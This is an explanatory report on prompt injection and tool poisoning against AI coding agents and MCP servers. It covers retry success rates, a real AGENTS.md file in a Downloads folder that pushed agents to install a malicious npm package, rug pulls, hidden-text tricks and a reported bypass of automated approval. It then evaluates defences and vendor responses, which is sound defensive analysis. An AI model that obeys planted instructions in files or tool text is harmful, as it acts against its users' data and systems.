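A low success rate per attempt offers less protection than it seems to, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and an 87% chance in 200. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one text will often resist a similar one, but retries still help attackers. VentureBeat reported results from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic tested on tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a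 single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%.

The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so a good result for coding does not show that a model is safe when it browses the web or controls a desktop.

Repeating one of these attacks can take almost no effort. A stranger can post a second issue on GitHub or send Sentry another fake error report. One poisoned rule file can also reach many people. If 10,000 agents read it and 0.4% obeyed, the attacker would have 40 victims.

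### Attacks found in use

Invariant Labs, Pillar and Tenet all carried out their attacks as research. Evidence of criminals using these methods is much thinner.

*Markdown Is the New Executable* (Forever Security, 22 October 2026) describes the clearest case. Forever, which sells software that monitors AI agents, caught a coding agent on a customer's machine trying to install `function-color`, a known malicious npm package. The instruction came from an `AGENTS.md` file in the Downloads folder, where the agent had started its session. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026), the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines until near the end, where it presented installing the package as a tool setup step before the user's task.

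Forever's software blocked the installation before any code ran, so the attack was not completed. Nobody knows how the file got there. The researchers showed that a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, and can choose its name and contents, but they have no evidence that the attacker used this method.

This attack could still catch a developer who vets the rule files in every project, because the Downloads folder is not a project and few people would think to look for rules there. Forever reported that about half of its customers had run a coding agent in that folder. The attack is also not limited to one company's agent. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) explains that since September 2026, Claude Code has read `AGENTS.md` when a folder has no `CLAUDE.md`, Claude Code's own rule file.

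In Forever's own tests, Codex obeyed the planted instructions in more than 90% of attempts and Claude Code in about half (rulestack, 2026, *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*). Forever has a commercial reason to stress the danger, and it chose the test conditions. But the text it used on Codex came from an attack that someone had actually attempted.

Other incidents involving agents' tools are easy to confuse with prompt injection. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, an MCP server distributed as an npm package that let agents send email, contained code that secretly copied every message to an outside address. People were using the server, but its author didn't need to trick a model, because the server's own code copied the emails that agents sent at users' request.

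*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports a similar case on 29 October 2026, when Cursor's extension marketplace carried a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. People who installed or updated the extension on Windows or macOS then may have received the malicious version. Here too the danger was in the code that users installed, so even a model that resisted every planted instruction could not have protected them.

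## What defences have been tried, and who has taken responsibility for them?

Developers have tried having agent applications show planted text to the user, check whether it has changed since approval, scan it for instructions, and restrict what the agent can do after reading it. They have also tried training models to resist planted instructions.

### Showing users the full text

The obvious remedy for the shortened dialogs in Invariant Labs' tests is to display everything the model will receive. In July 2026, Rashidi tested how much this would help by building a malicious MCP server with eight attacks, including a rug pull. The attacks placed text in tool descriptions, parameter descriptions, default values, tool names and error messages.

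All eight texts reached the model's context. Four got past a simple filter that looked for a commanding phrase and a sensitive term in the same text. One of those four used invisible characters, so it also did not appear on the approval screen. The protocol did not require renewed approval for any of the eight, including the rug pull. The results were the same with three separately written server libraries.

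By this measure, a person could have seen seven of the eight attacks, but only by reading every parameter, default value and error message, and by looking again after the rug pull. Rashidi used basic stand-ins for the filter and the screen, and no language model, so the counts do not show how a real product would perform or how often an attack would succeed.

Rashidi proposed that approval screens show a placeholder for any character they cannot display, as web browsers do, or reject the text, and that they also prompt the user about risky default values. One of the eight attacks set a testing tool's default options to switch off the agent's sandbox, and an agent might accept those defaults without comment.

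Even a complete display helps only if the user can judge what it contains. In *Jumping the line* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits warned that approval could turn the user into a "rubber stamp". A developer working in an unfamiliar programming language is unlikely to notice a harmful addition to a plausible command. Approving each tool call also comes late, because a poisoned description can influence the model before it calls any tool.

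### Pinning descriptions

Pinning addresses the rug pull. When the user approves a tool, the client computes a short fingerprint of its description, called a hash. Whenever the server sends the description again, the client computes a new hash and blocks the tool if the two differ, since that means the text has changed. Trail of Bits offers a program, mcp-context-protector, that works this way.

Pinning would have caught the malicious server in the WhatsApp attack when it changed its description on the second launch. It would not have stopped Invariant Labs' addition tool, which was malicious from the start. Nor does it stop an attack through a planted GitHub issue, because tool results are supposed to differ from one call to the next. Legitimate servers change their descriptions too, and a user who receives many requests to approve updates may stop reading them.

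The software also has to check the pin. Plugin4Shell, disclosed in September 2026, showed coding agents failing to verify plugin code that was supposed to be pinned.

### Scanning for instructions

Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that checks tool descriptions for unusual length, encoded text and phrases that resemble instructions. They ran it on their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public MCP servers. It caught 20 of the scenarios and wrongly flagged nine of the harmless descriptions (7.2%).

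All the catches came from the search for instruction-like phrases, and the other two checks produced only false alarms. Six of the nine false alarms were descriptions that directed the model to a related tool, which is ordinary and useful advice.

In some of the 25 missed scenarios, the instructions were outside the description. In others, they were phrased as a policy or written in another language. The scanner also missed the attack on the values passed to a tool, which was one of the most successful in the tests against models. The 44% detection rate therefore doesn't measure the share of successful attacks the scanner would prevent.

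Rule files are harder to scan because they consist of instructions even when they are harmless. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* tested five prompt injection detectors on 100 rule files from public repositories and on copies of the same files with PackHallu's text added. The study found these error rates:

| Detector | Poisoned files missed | Harmless files flagged |
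|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | 100% | 3% |
| DataSentinel | 49% | 16% |
| PromptGuard | 46% | 5% |
| PIShield | 21% | 11% |
| PromptArmor | 20% | 34% |

PromptArmor, which used GPT-5 to judge each file, missed the fewest attacks but flagged a third of the harmless files. PIShield had a better balance between missed attacks and false alarms, but its false alarms would still make it tiresome to use. If one rule file in 1,000 were poisoned, PIShield would flag about 110 harmless files per 1,000 and have a 79% chance of catching the poisoned one.

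### Limits on access and data flow

Other defences assume that the model will sometimes obey the attacker, so they limit what it can do. The owner of the Pacman project could have given the agent an access token valid only for that repository. The agent would still have read the planted issue, but GitHub would have refused its request for the private files. A developer can also switch off individual tools in GitHub's MCP server, such as the one that opens pull requests if the agent only needs to summarise issues.

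Invariant Labs proposed a more flexible rule, under which an agent may have access to many repositories but use only one per session. In the GitHub exploit, the rule would have worked like this:

1. The agent reads the issues in the Pacman repository, which ties the session to that repository.
2. Following the planted issue, it asks to read a file in a private repository. Software outside the model compares the two repository names and blocks the call.
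3. The agent can still open a pull request on the Pacman project, but it has no private files to put in it.

The rule does not require anyone to recognise the issue as an attack, but it also blocks legitimate work across repositories, such as updating an app in one repository after a change to a library in a different one, or copying a fix from a private project into a public one. The developer would have to split such work into separate sessions and copy the material between them by hand.

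The rule also does not prevent some attacks. A session confined to the Pacman repository could still expose private text that the agent got from a local file or an email tool. An attacker who wanted the agent to write insecure code would need only that one repository.

Server developers can impose limits as well. In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) built test servers for email, documents and cryptocurrency, then added lists of permitted destinations, checks on sensitive values and better logs. In one test, the attacker hid the name of a chat channel in an image. The agent posted to the attacker's channel in all five runs with the original server and in none with the hardened server, though it still posted its message elsewhere each time.

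Their broader results were mixed. Hardening cut attack success from 33.3% to zero for email and from 75% to 50% for cryptocurrency, but success rose from 8.3% to 25% for documents. Each comparison involved only 36 runs, so the increase may be due to chance. An automated code check had found no remaining faults in the hardened document server, yet some attacks still succeeded, which suggests that developers should test the whole agent as well as the server's code.

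### Model training and automated approval

Differences in training probably explain much of the gap between models in the tool poisoning tests, but customers have little assurance that a resistant model will stay resistant. Shaikh and Montaruli noted that no provider offers a contractual guarantee against injection. Eight of the 18 model names in their study had no fixed version date, so the same name could later refer to a model that behaves differently.

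Some coding agents also automate approval, using software to select which actions need the user's attention. This could reduce the number of approval prompts that people click through, but the automated check can fail too, and an outside researcher has already bypassed the one in Claude Code.

### How Cursor and GitHub responded

Pillar Security reported the rules file backdoor to Cursor and GitHub before publishing it. Cursor replied that the risk was the user's responsibility, and GitHub said that users were responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

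On 1 May 2025, about six weeks after Pillar's article, GitHub began warning users when a file on its site contained hidden Unicode text. This helps reviewers catch text they could not have been expected to see, but it does not help with a malicious rule in readable English or a rule file that a developer downloads from another site.

In August 2025 GitHub also added scanning to its MCP server for secrets such as passwords and access keys. According to GitHub, the server checks the inputs to tool calls that involve public repositories and blocks any call containing an exposed secret, unless the user chooses to proceed. The protection is on by default, but GitHub acknowledged that it does not stop leaks of other private data. The original exploit leaked a salary and a plan to move to South America, so the scanning would probably not have stopped it.

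In December 2025, GitHub (2025) announced two more defences. Before the agent receives an issue or pull request, the server now removes invisible characters, hidden HTML and other text that a reader would not see. This filtering is also on by default. It would not have removed the text of the Pacman issue, which was visible.

The second defence, lockdown mode, comes closer to stopping that attack because it is designed to keep outsiders' issues from the agent, and the attacker in Invariant Labs' demonstration was an outsider. A user has to turn it on. The server then withholds anything posted in a public repository by someone without push access, the permission to change the project's code directly. An agent that requests an outsider's issue or pull request gets an error, and one that requests the comments on an issue gets only those from people with push access. Private repositories are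 unaffected.

Some jobs, however, depend on reading what outsiders write. GitHub's documentation for automated workflows says that jobs such as issue triage, spam detection, planning and public reports may need lockdown turned off, provided that they have other safeguards.

Lockdown mode is also awkward for people reading someone else's project. In Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026), a tester without push access tried to read two issues in a public repository. Both requests failed, even though one issue's author was probably a maintainer. The error message showed that the tester's token lacked permission to check the author's access.

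The filter has had at least one security flaw. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*, a server shared by several people could apply one user's view of a repository's permissions to another user's request. Text from an untrusted contributor could therefore reach the model.

### What the protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification only recommends that users be able to refuse tool calls. It is firmer about annotations, which are optional labels a server can attach to a tool. The protocol's maintainers explained in March that four of these labels are hints about whether a tool only reads data, might destroy data, can safely run twice, or interacts with the outside world (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A malicious server could label a destructive tool as read-only.

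Under an April 2026 draft on the Model Context Protocol site, clients "MUST" treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This formal requirement does not specify what a client should do with an untrusted tool's main description. The model needs some description of what the tool does, so a client can distrust the text and still pass it to the model unchanged.

The Model Context Protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 did not close this gap. Its full list of changes includes no requirement to renew consent, check tool descriptions or pin them. The security changes mainly concern logins. For example, a client must not reuse credentials from one authorisation service with another. That protects users' accounts, but a poisoned description can come from a server the user has logged in to correctly.

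A server can now pause during a tool call to request more information or confirmation from the user without holding a connection open. In the Model Context Protocol release announcement, the database company Supabase said it wanted to use this to confirm queries that would delete data. The change could help honest servers, but it doesn't protect users from malicious ones, which can skip the request.

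The maintainers are also considering new labels for trust and sensitivity. In the spring of 2026, the Model Context Protocol working documents listed that proposal as a draft. They also listed the question of how annotations should interact with security and human approval as open.

### Five rejected reports

Shaikh and Montaruli asked four organisations to fix weaknesses related to tool poisoning in 2026. They filed five reports, and the organisations rejected all of them:

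- **The MCP software kit:** its maintainers said that protection against rug pulls should come from the host application's review of tool calls, not from a notice that the attacker controls.
- **LangChain (two reports):** the company said its library was meant to pass on information exactly as the server supplied it, and was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". It closed a second report, about skipped checks on tool inputs, by saying that the software was working as intended.
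- **Microsoft:** it said an attacker would already have to control the MCP server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes such servers as trusted.
- **deepset, which makes the Haystack framework:** it said users should vet MCP servers as they would any other outside service. It did agree to make this clearer in its documentation.

Shaikh and Montaruli also examined the code of the frameworks in their study and found no intentional defence against poisoned descriptions. Two frameworks had accidental protection. AG2 rarely completed the malicious calls that models requested. Pydantic AI refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 scenarios that copied a trusted tool's name and helped lower its overall attack success rate to 16.6%.

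### Where the duty could fall

Microsoft and deepset's argument is reasonable when a user installs an unknown server. Developers already have to decide which software packages to trust, and no framework can make that decision for them. The argument is weaker for the GitHub exploit, where the server was trustworthy and a stranger wrote the planted text. Users also cannot vet a description that their application shortens or changes without notifying them.

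LangChain's position has some merit for content scanning, because a library that rejected or rewrote descriptions would break some legitimate tools, as the false alarms show. The objection does not apply to detecting changes, because comparing two hashes requires no judgement about what a description means. A framework could implement this check once for every application built on it, and leave each application's developers to decide whether to ask the user.

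The client and its host application are best placed to act, because they display the approval screen and decide what enters the model's context. Rashidi's proposals for a faithful display and renewed consent both depend on the client and host. The MCP maintainers' reply to Shaikh and Montaruli also makes the host responsible, but reviewing tool calls is not enough if the host hides part of a call or never shows that a description has changed.

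Shaikh and Montaruli want the protocol to set requirements too. They suggested labelling text as either description or instruction, and having clients pin descriptions and warn users about changes. The label would do little against a malicious server, which could mislabel its text. A pinning requirement would be more useful because outsiders could test whether a client complied. The protocol could not force an application to obey, but a "MUST" would make it harder for a vendor to defend a silent change of description as intended behaviour.
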